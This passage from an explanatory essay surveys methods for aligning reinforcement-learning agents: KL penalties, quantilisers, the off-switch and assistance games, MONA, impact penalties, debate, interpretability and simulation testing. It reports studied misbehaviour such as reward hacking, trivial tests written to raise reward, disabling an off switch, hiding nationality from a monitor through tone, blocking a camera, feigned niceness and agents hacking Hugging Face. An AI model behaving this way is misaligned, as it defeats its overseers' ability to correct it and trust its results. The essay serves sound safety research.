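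The two reward models they tested seemed not to have this problem. If the system had used the best adversarial text they found for one model in 1% of its responses, its KL divergence would have risen by 13 nats and its average reward by only about 0.02. A reward with a maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer, also avoids the problem. But some of the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton suggest, such as sales and likes, have no obvious maximum, and a few extreme results can dominate the average.

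### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule that is unaffected by the size of such errors. Her *quantiliser*, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks human-like actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by how likely a human would be to take it.

In the earlier example, the cheat is the top 1% of human actions. A quantiliser cheats 2% of the time with q at 0.5, 10% of the time with q at 0.1, and always with q at 0.01. Raising the cheat's reward from 1 to 100 would not change these figures, but it would make the KL-penalised policy cheat almost every time, even with β at 0.5.

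The guarantee follows from the sampling rule. If D(a) is the human probability of action a, the quantiliser's probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by the harm c(a), which can't be negative, and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D)/q

If the human-like actions cause £50 of harm on average, a quantiliser with q set to 0.1 causes at most £500 on average. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. Taylor also showed that no other strategy guarantees a better result for the same limit on harm.

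The limit weakens quickly when the agent makes many decisions. If the agent can make an action ten times as likely at each of 20 decisions, it can make a particular sequence 10²⁰ times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, under an assumption about how harm arises.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much the stated reward can underestimate an action. If an action could be far better than its reward suggests, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee.

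Carey tested the method on a car caught between two hills, a simulated hopping robot, and video pinball. Programs trained only for reward gamed the reward in all three. In pinball, the program trapped the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce indefinitely. Quantilisers did better than these programs on all three tasks. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied. These quantilisers learned from limited recordings, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

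### The cost in ability

Brilliant and disastrous actions can be equally rare among people, and neither method can distinguish between them. Suppose people choose the best move in some position once in 10,000 times. A system that plays it reliably diverges from human behaviour by 9.2 nats, and a plan that needs 20 such moves diverges by 184. A quantiliser would need q set to 0.0001 to play the single move reliably, which would allow up to 10,000 times the human level of harm.

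Sullivan and Koller describe the same trade-off for language models, proving that any cap on drift also caps reward. Cohen and colleagues say their method could lead to a system that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic, but not to "A+ performance".

Holding a system close to human behaviour does little to reduce its performance, and may even improve it, while the system is still learning to do what people can do, as with AlphaStar. The constraint conflicts more with performance once the system could surpass the people it imitates, and surpassing them is the main reason to train it on experience.

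### Reasoning training without a KL penalty

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models used a KL penalty. The penalty is no longer standard in published work on reasoning. DeepSeek kept only a very weak one in 2025, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses none by default. The paper also reports training a Llama model with the penalty at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. The model exploited its AI judge in much the same way at all four. Some safety training still includes the penalty, as in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026).

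Besides discouraging cheating, the penalty can help keep the model's wording human. When every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, the optimal policy with a penalty makes all correct answers more likely by the same factor. If clear working was originally 1,000 times as common as gibberish ending in the right answer, it stays 1,000 times as common. With the penalty's weight, β, set to zero, the objective no longer refers to the original model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting. Whether the wording stays human then depends on where training starts and how far it goes.

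### Adding human data after experience

An agent like Silver's planned superlearner would have no human reference to stay close to while it learned. Its developers could still fine-tune it on human examples afterwards or combine it with a language model.

Fine-tuning would probably change how the agent talks and what it does in situations like those in the examples used. DeepSeek's few thousand rewritten examples greatly improved its model's ability to follow instructions, but that model had already been trained on trillions of words. Sullivan and Koller's proven limit on drift under fine-tuning could be very loose for an agent that began without any language.

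Imitation training also does little to remove behaviour that people never show. In the example above, the action people never took added only 0.05 to the divergence that this training reduces. An agent that rarely cheats, but increases its reward when it does, could keep cheating and still imitate the human examples almost perfectly.

If a separate language model wrote the agent's messages, as in Meta's Diplomacy agent Cicero, the agent could sound human while reward still determined its choices. The language model would have to describe plans based on concepts it might lack. Letting it veto the agent's choices, or using it as the reference for further training, would influence those choices too, but would bring back the problems of imperfect imitation.

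There seems to be no published experiment on whether human data added late in training changes the motives of an agent that first learned from its own experience, or only its outward behaviour. A suitable test would train an agent from experience where cheating earns reward, fine-tune it on human examples that offer no chance to cheat, and then make cheating possible again. *Alignment Pretraining* presents evidence that language models tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining. This is a reason to expect some of the cheating to return, because the agent would have learned how to earn reward before it learned from human examples.

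### Simulating particular people

The most cautious option is to train the AI only to imitate people. Biddulph (2026), in *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, proposes training a pretrained language model a little further so that it reliably does what a specific person would do. The AI would in a sense be trivially aligned with that person. It could work faster and more cheaply than they do, and many copies could run at once.

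*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) describes models that emulate a single user's personality, values and preferences. The user would decide what is worth doing, and the models would do it and screen incoming messages for manipulation. Gwern expects the models to help protect individuals but says they can't solve the larger problems of alignment.

Biddulph makes the strong assumptions that the simulation is faithful for any cognitive task and that all the most capable AIs are pure simulators. Biddulph concedes that a simulator may not be the most capable kind of AI, which would give competing companies a reason to add RL. Powerful simulators could also be very harmful and destabilising, so Biddulph wants society to discuss carefully how to deploy them.

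Leaving out RL removes one danger that Cohen and colleagues identify, because nothing in the training then searches for the imitator's mistakes. An inhuman behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,026 stays that rare, whereas an RL agent with a budget of 10 nats can make it certain. But if a million copies of the imitator each had one conversation, the behaviour would still appear about 45 times. Many copies working at high speed would also face situations that the person being imitated never does, where the imitator's guesses are least reliable. Even a perfect imitation of a dishonest person would be dishonest.

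## Learning what people want without imitating them

Penalties for departing from human behaviour and simulations of particular people both use what people do as a guide to what the agent should do. Two other approaches leave the agent free to act in its own way. In one, the agent has to work out what a person wants. In the other, its designers try to build concern for people into its reward.

### The assistance game

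In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game by these parts:

- the possible situations s, and the actions a_H and a_R open to the person and the assistant
- a goal θ, which varies from game to game and which only the person can see
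- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The person's policy π_H can depend on θ. The assistant's policy π_R can depend only on what has happened so far, including everything the person has done. The score for a pair of policies is

J(π_H, π_R) = the expected sum over all steps t of γ^(t−1) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

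For a given way of behaving by the person, the best assistant is the one that makes J largest.

In RLHF, an agent is rewarded for approval, so it can gain by fooling the people who judge it. In an assistance game, approval is only evidence about θ. If θ were the user's fitness, the coach that shook the step tracker would get no reward for delighting the user. The assistant also has a reason to ask questions, since a better idea of θ leads to more reward.

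### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this reasoning to an agent that could disable its own off switch. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or let the person decide. Suppose it believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
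- Letting the person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is the better choice because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. More generally, if U is the action's unknown value, deferring to a well-informed person is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least zero and at least the average of U. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the off switch working, even though nobody rewarded it for obedience.

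The result assumes that the agent is uncertain about what the person wants and that the person is at least somewhat rational. If the person chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, deferring to them is worth 6 − 14e. That value is 4.6 when they are wrong 10% of the time and falls to zero when they are wrong about 43% of the time.

### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier ones had around ten or fewer. The game is set in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each change earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses 1 point if it takes it further away.

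Proximal policy optimization, the older alternative to GRPO, did badly. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version built 7% of the house, partly because the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building so it can do the work itself.

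AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. Like AlphaZero's network, its network suggests moves and estimates their value, but it also predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The search simulates a move, samples a likely human response, and averages the reward over the possible goals. If the network gives a 70% chance that a spot should hold a brick and a 30% chance that it should be empty, placing a brick is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chances are 40% and 60%, it is worth −0.2, and the assistant is better off working elsewhere until it has seen more.

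Laidlaw and colleagues first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated builder on houses it had not practised on. Alone, the builder completed 71% of the house in 200 actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80%, and the builder needed only 158 actions. In a separate comparison, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, while an assistant trained by imitation, roughly as developers fine-tune chat models, built 3%. The comparison did not include RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in a long building task.

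Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant, and with an expert human helper, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several of AssistanceZero's behaviors came from inferring the goal. For example, when a person broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed the others.

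### How much human data it needed

The assistant learned from its own experience by practising with a simulated person, but the simulation needed human data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half with a human helper. They compared models trained on these recordings with models that had learned to build by RL alone. They measured each model's error in predicting the moves of people working alone, which is similar to pretraining loss, so lower is better.

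| Simulated person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization, no recordings | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero, no recordings | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models without recordings built much faster than people and predicted people poorly, and the assistants trained with these models performed worst. The best assistants came from combining imitation with search, the piKL method from Diplomacy. As in Overcooked, training with a partner that plays too well prepared assistants poorly for working with people.

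Eighteen sessions is very little data compared with the trillions of words used to train a chat model. But the goals also came from people, since the blueprints were houses that participants in an earlier study had designed. The assistant therefore learned what houses look like and how builders behave from human data, and learned how to help through RL.

A general assistant would need the same knowledge about everything people might want. For chat models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing descriptions of many tasks, having one language model play the user, and having another judge whether the assistant completed the task. Those two models would reintroduce most of the human prior. The judge would have the task description, so the assistant could not succeed just by fooling the simulated user, but it could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

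### Telling preferences from mistakes

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that an agent cannot infer a person's preferences from behaviour alone. Behaviour depends both on what a person prefers and on how they act on those preferences, including their mistakes. If a builder leaves a gap in a wall, they may want a window, or they may have missed a block in a wall meant to be solid. In the extreme case, a person might want exactly what they do and act perfectly on it, or want the opposite and fail every time. Both explanations fit every possible observation, so observing more behaviour doesn't help. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the absurd ones are about as simple as the true one. An agent needs some assumption about human error that it didn't get from watching people.

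Laidlaw and colleagues got around this by giving their five builders the blueprints. Because the researchers knew the goal, they could see which moves were mistakes and train a model to make similar ones. Nobody can specify in this way what a person wants from a career or a marriage, so the agent would have to assume that people's mistakes there resemble the ones they make in cases where someone knows the goal.

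People manage to read each other's wishes by using shared assumptions, for example that someone who says "oops" has made a mistake. Developers could build such assumptions into an AI. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, but it means that no amount of observation will show whether the assumptions are right.

### When the agent stops asking

Byrnes listed five doubts about assistance games in a comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, while saying he was not fully confident in them. One is the "problem of fully updated deference": an agent that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the agent's uncertainty by a probability p that the action is good, which makes the effect easy to calculate. With the same stakes of +10 and −20:

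| p | Acting | Deferring to someone always right | Deferring to someone wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

When the agent is 99% sure an action is good, it does better to ignore a person who is occasionally wrong. The natural reply to this objection is that ignoring the person serves their own interests if the agent's confidence is justified. But the two objections compound each other when the agent is confidently wrong. Suppose it has mistaken a habit for a preference and believes the action is 99% likely to be good when the true figure is 60%. It will act and lose 2 on average, when deferring would have gained 5.3. The person's attempts to stop it no longer help, because the agent treats them as more human error.

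Another reply is to separate stopping from the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown command to the assistance game, along with a variable for whether the person wants the agent off. The agent can defer to the person, block its own shutdown or shut itself down. The command is meant to work like an emergency stop, with a value that doesn't depend on the task. A "non-Archimedean" utility is one in which some considerations outrank others however much of the others is at stake, so no gain on the task, however large, would justify ignoring the command. This would handle the table case, but developers would still have to train an agent that really has such a utility.

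Byrnes also has doubts about building such an agent. He worries that ontology identification, which is easy in Minecraft because a goal there is just a grid of blocks, would be harder elsewhere, and that the agent might take control of its reward signal. He suspects that the method wouldn't work with the powerful learning algorithms he expects, and he isn't convinced that a superintelligence would be much safer if it wanted whatever one person wants at the moment.

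### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes expects agents trained on ordinary rewards to be indifferent to people, so he is looking for a reward that would make them care. He calls nearly all existing rewards "behaviourist", meaning that they depend only on what the agent visibly does and what happens in the world. Game scores and RLHF rewards are both examples.

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that better policing won't fix these reward functions. For example, developers might offer an agent a fake chance to escape and punish it for trying. He compares this to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished several times. If a riot left the front door open and a bus was waiting outside, the prisoner would still get on it, because the punishments only taught him which attempts fail and didn't make him want to stay.

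A non-behaviourist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of a person frightened by a spider. Believing that the spider is nearby is unpleasant even when it is out of sight, so the person can't feel better just by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks this is because a learned predictor links thoughts to reward and responds to thoughts that resemble seeing a spider. People can likewise feel bad about a friend's suffering in another country. An agent built this way would gain nothing by looking away from someone it had hurt.

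The idea comes from Byrnes's theory of the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the theory approvingly as two interacting systems, one that learns during the animal's lifetime and another, mostly hardwired, that supplies goals and rewards. The theory has to explain how hardwired circuits could recognise a learned thought such as "my friend is sad". Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) proposes an answer. Designers of an agent face much the same problem when they look for the concepts "person" or "harm" inside a network.

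### Sympathy, approval and pride

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers which human drives to copy. *Sympathy Reward* makes a person feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* works the same way when the friend is thinking about that person. Byrnes would leave out the hostile versions, which make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights, by making the agent always regard everyone as a friend.

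Neither sympathy nor a desire for approval is safe alone. Sympathy could lead a powerful agent to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, and a desire for approval could lead it to brainwash people into admiring it. But in people, the desire for approval also produces pride, and someone can take pride in being honest when nobody is watching. Byrnes points out that a person may even want to live up to the standards of a cartoon character, who can't be brainwashed because the character doesn't exist. He hopes this kind of pride would restrain the agent's sympathy. He argues that there should be some strength at which sympathy influences the agent without overriding its other motives, though he doesn't know what that strength is.

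The agent also has to apply these drives to the right beings. It will treat people the way people treat bacteria if it cares about too few kinds of beings, and it may spend resources on the welfare of objects such as teddy bears if it cares about too many kinds of things.

Byrnes leans towards building such an agent by letting it watch a lot of video of people, then finding its concepts for human emotions and connecting them to the reward. The agent would also talk with real people, and its developers would choose whose approval it wanted. This approach takes a lot of human data, but the agent would have no built-in tendency to copy what it observes.

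Developers face a dilemma over whether to keep updating the connection between an agent's concepts and its reward. If they keep updating it from labelled examples, new situations will eventually arise where the labels no longer match what the developers meant, and the agent will learn to exploit the difference. If they stop, the agent's concepts will keep changing until the old labels lose their meaning.

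Byrnes currently favours an agent that would take pride in working out the truth and telling people, even when it is unwelcome, and would advise them on how to protect the world from other AIs. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives less. He calls the work "very very far short" of a fleshed-out plan. In *The technical alignment problem*, revised in January 2026, he writes that nobody, himself included, knows how to solve the problem.

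### Doubts about copying human drives

A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* objected that a capable agent tends towards extreme solutions when it optimises any single number hard enough. On this view, reward is only one part of the design, along with pretraining, the environment and other constraints. Byrnes had also contrasted people, who learn to drive in about 30 hours, with self-driving cars. Commenters on the post replied that learner drivers already have years of experience of the world, and that society has spent a century adapting roads to human abilities. Kindness may similarly depend on upbringing and institutions, in which case the drives alone would not reproduce it. Byrnes accepts that the same drives could have different effects in a machine that doesn't grow up in a human body and culture.

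A commenter on Byrnes's *Notes* doubted that designers could keep the friendly drives and drop the hostile ones, because the same processes probably produce both. Byrnes also worries that an agent that can't feel spite might be worse at simulating what people feel, and sympathy as he describes it relies on that simulation.

The most serious gap, which he points out himself, is that his case against behaviourist rewards doesn't explain exactly how the argument would fail for rewards based on an agent's thoughts. The thought detector will sometimes be wrong, and RL could teach an agent to do harm without thinking anything the detector recognises, much as training a language model against a monitor can teach it to leave its plans out of its reasoning.

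Humans are the main evidence that such a reward can work, but the evidence is mixed because some people are kind and others are ruthless. Byrnes wants to explain these differences in personality by differences in the strength of innate drives. A commenter who had looked into the research linking personality to genes and the brain warned him that he might be starting almost from scratch.

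## Limiting what is optimised and checking the result

Developers who can't be sure of an agent's motives can still restrict what its training rewards, or examine the agent before relying on it. These methods don't require the agent to behave like a person, but they all depend on some human input.

### MONA

The fitness coach that hid a paint shaker for a year gained from hiding it because its reward counted later weeks as well as the present one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut that connection. MONA, a Google DeepMind method, is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary RL adjusts each action to increase the total of all the rewards that follow. MONA adjusts it to increase only

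r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests earn a reward of 1 if correct, whether thorough or trivial. The program then earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones. Under ordinary RL, the total is 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds of test count as 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial ones.

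Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with a Gemini model, training it ten times with each method on the same rewards. The models trained with ordinary RL earned more of the measured reward, but their programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's profession as stable, but suggested further checks on the employment history of an otherwise identical English teacher. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. With MONA, the model scored about as well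 as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The monitor probably didn't cause the hidden code. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone.

A grid-world experiment tested longer plans. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, but the MONA agent did not.

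MONA works only if the overseer judges actions in advance. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a frozen model make the decision. The trained model learned to sway the frozen one with its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Judging actions in advance conflicts with Silver and Sutton's plan to reward measured consequences and have agents pursue goals for months or years. A MONA agent can follow a long plan, but training teaches it only steps that the overseer can recognise as useful.

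Top players at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Byrnes objects that the method limits a system's abilities too much, which fits his view that a system must choose actions by their results to go far beyond human knowledge.

How much that matters depends on the task. In Go, the rules reliably show whether a surprising move was good. A surprising way to make money might be brilliant or fraudulent, and the profit alone won't show which. An AI trained with MONA could still outperform people, since judging a plan is usually easier than making one. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where developers can still catch and fix most failures.

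MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that just returns the answers a test expects. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Developers would have to keep each step small enough for someone to check, which becomes harder as agents can do more in one step.

### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty lets the agent plan ahead but charges it for changing too much. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), replaces the reward R with

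R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅)

- Qᵢ(s,a) is how well the agent could pursue some other goal i after taking action a in situation s.
- ∅ means doing nothing.
- λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot earns 1 for taking a shortcut that breaks a machine and 0.9 for going round it. There are two other goals, with values of 10 and 6 if the robot does nothing. The shortcut lowers them to 4 and 1, while the detour changes them to 9.8 and 6.1. With λ at 0.67:

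Shortcut: 1 − 0.67 × (6 + 5)/16 = 0.54

Detour: 0.9 − 0.67 × (0.2 + 0.1)/16 = 0.89

The robot goes round, although nobody told it that breaking machines is bad. The penalty also applies to gains in ability. If someone is about to switch the robot off, disabling the switch would let it achieve far more than doing nothing would, so disabling it carries a large penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using 30 other randomly generated goals. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner where it could not be moved back out, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. The full AUP agent avoided all three and also passed the other two tests. A simpler version that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch, because the shutdown was still more than one step away.

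*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in a harder game, SafeLife, where patterns of living cells grow and die by themselves and an agent can disturb them just by walking past. The paper used a single extra goal, which a small network derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

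| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% as many | Higher |
| Removing cells | About 75% as many | About the same |
| Building among more fragile cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |

When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving altogether.

Random goals spare people from listing every possible harm, but not from making other judgements. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that doing nothing is a terrible default for an agent driving on a motorway. It also describes how a chemical plant penalised for the weight of its waste might choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Developers might start with a high λ, the strength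 of the penalty, and lower it until the agent does something useful, but the agent could go straight from doing nothing to causing harm.

An agent might also avoid the penalty by building another agent. Armstrong argues in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* that this second agent could gain great power without triggering the penalty, because the penalty is based only on what the first agent could achieve.

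*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted AUP to language models by replacing the other goals with scores from AI overseers. For each of 300 real software problems, a Claude model wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough fix. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the thorough fix. Ten copies of a weaker Claude model scored each fix, and the penalty measured how far the scores differed from those for the minimal fix.

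The system also adjusted λ as it went. With a target of 5% flawed fixes, it raised λ by 0.285 after each flawed choice and lowered it by 0.015 after each sound one, so the changes balance when one choice in 20 is flawed.

| Rule for choosing a fix | Flawed | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Penalty, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Penalty, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
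| Always the minimal fix | 0% | 12.0% |

The method met its 5% target, but solved only slightly more problems than always choosing the minimal fix. It also needed feedback after each choice on whether the fix was flawed, which is often the hardest information to get in real use. Overman and Bayati add that a limit on the long-run rate of failures is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Because the overseers are language models, the method also relies on human data, which the random goals did not need.

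### Debate

Overseers may have to judge work that is beyond their own abilities. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. Self-play can train both systems to win the judge's verdict.

Checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. Few people could quickly tell whether 8,051 is prime, but if a debater says it equals 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers and confirm that it isn't. An opponent also reduces the judge's work. If one debater presents a proof with 1,000 steps, the other can name the step it disputes, and the judge only has to check that one.

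Debate can fail when an argument contains a mistake that the opponent can't locate. Overman and Bayati cite theoretical work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) on when debate remains reliable despite such obfuscated arguments. The evidence from language models is mixed. Overman and Bayati also cite Kenton and colleagues (2024), who found that weak models can judge strong ones effectively in some settings but not in others.

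Training debaters by self-play resembles training AlphaGo Zero, except that a judge, rather than the rules of Go, decides who wins. But a judge can fall for a bad argument, and self-play would then teach both debaters to make more arguments like it.

An agent that learned without human data would also have to argue in terms the judge understands. It could present a line of play, as AlphaZero did for the grandmasters, or a proof that Lean can check. But to argue that a plan is harmless, it would have to mean the same thing by "harmless" as the judge does. Rewarding it for winning the argument would teach it which words persuade people, whether or not it used those words as people do.

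Irving, who first proposed debate, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026).

### Reading and steering the network

Interpretability researchers examine the network's internals, so they don't rely on the agent to explain itself. Linear probes, which researchers used to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero, need examples labelled by people or by a program people wrote. Dimensionality reduction needs no labels and finds a small number of patterns that account for much of a layer's activity. Attribution, which also needs no labels, estimates how much each part of that activity raised or lowered an output, such as the agent's estimate of its future reward.

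*Understanding RL Vision* applied these two techniques together to an agent trained by RL to play the video game CoinRun. They revealed features that detected objects in the game, and showed which features made the agent expect success or failure. The researchers could use this to diagnose and edit the agent, provided it had trained in varied environments. But someone still had to look at each feature and recognise what it detected, which is easy for an obstacle in a game but could be much harder for a feature that combines things people never group together.

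The best recent evidence from a self-taught system comes from Schut and colleagues' 2025 study of AlphaZero. They found candidate concepts without labels but relied on grandmasters to interpret them. Most other recent work concerns language models. According to *OpenAI found features in AI models that correspond to different ‘personas’*, researchers found a feature linked to toxic replies and could make a model more or less toxic by adjusting it. They could tell what the feature did because its effects appeared in ordinary text. If an agent doesn't use language, researchers would have to infer this from its actions.

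Another approach is to build networks that are easier to interpret. Neurons in a normal language model each have thousands of connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training models whose neurons each have only a few dozen. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that, for simple behaviours, these models contain small circuits that people can understand and that are sufficient to produce the behaviour.

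Sparse connections don't depend on human text, so a company training an agent from scratch could try them too. But understanding a circuit for a simple behaviour is much easier than understanding a plan that lasts months. The method also doesn't identify the concept "person" for developers, so they would still face the problem of ontology identification.

### Testing agents in simulation

Silver told WIRED in April 2026 (*The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*) that Ineffable Intelligence would place agents in simulations where they learn to achieve goals and collaborate. Its researchers could then see how an agent treats others, including "lesser intelligences". He gave few details of the simulations. Ravi Mhatre, an investor in the company, told WIRED that the approach might produce better aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour.

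A simulation can give an agent thousands of chances to exploit weaker agents without hurting anybody. If it takes them, its developers get a valuable warning. Training in a simulator also can't reward an agent for exploiting features of the real world that the simulator lacks, as Farquhar and colleagues note. An agent trained without human data would never have read about safety tests, so it might be slower than a chatbot to suspect it was in one.

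Good behaviour in a simulation is much weaker evidence. If an agent treats weaker agents well in 3,000 independent trials, its developers can be 95% confident that it mistreats them less than once in 1,000 such situations, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But they can't extend this conclusion to situations missing from the simulation. For example, the weaker agents in the simulation might be useful partners, while some people outside it have nothing the agent needs. Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that, without techniques nobody has invented yet, a powerful agent of this kind that seems nice is almost certainly pretending. That is a prediction, but a simulation in which kindness always benefits the agent couldn't disprove it.

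Language models have already failed to carry good behaviour over from one setting to another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presents the incident as a case of misalignment. According to Pachocki, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. He writes that future AIs need to hold human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them.

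People would also have to decide what counts as treating a weaker agent well, and make the simulated humans realistic. Laidlaw and colleagues needed recordings of human players just to simulate someone building a house in Minecraft. Simulating how people respond to an agent that handles their money or health would take far more human data, though developers could keep that data out of training and use it only for testing.

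The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would also keep learning for years after leaving the simulation, but a test covers an agent only as it was when tested. Once an agent's reward depends on real customers, it may discover ways of exploiting them that were impossible in the simulation. Its developers would therefore have to keep testing it for as long as it kept learning.
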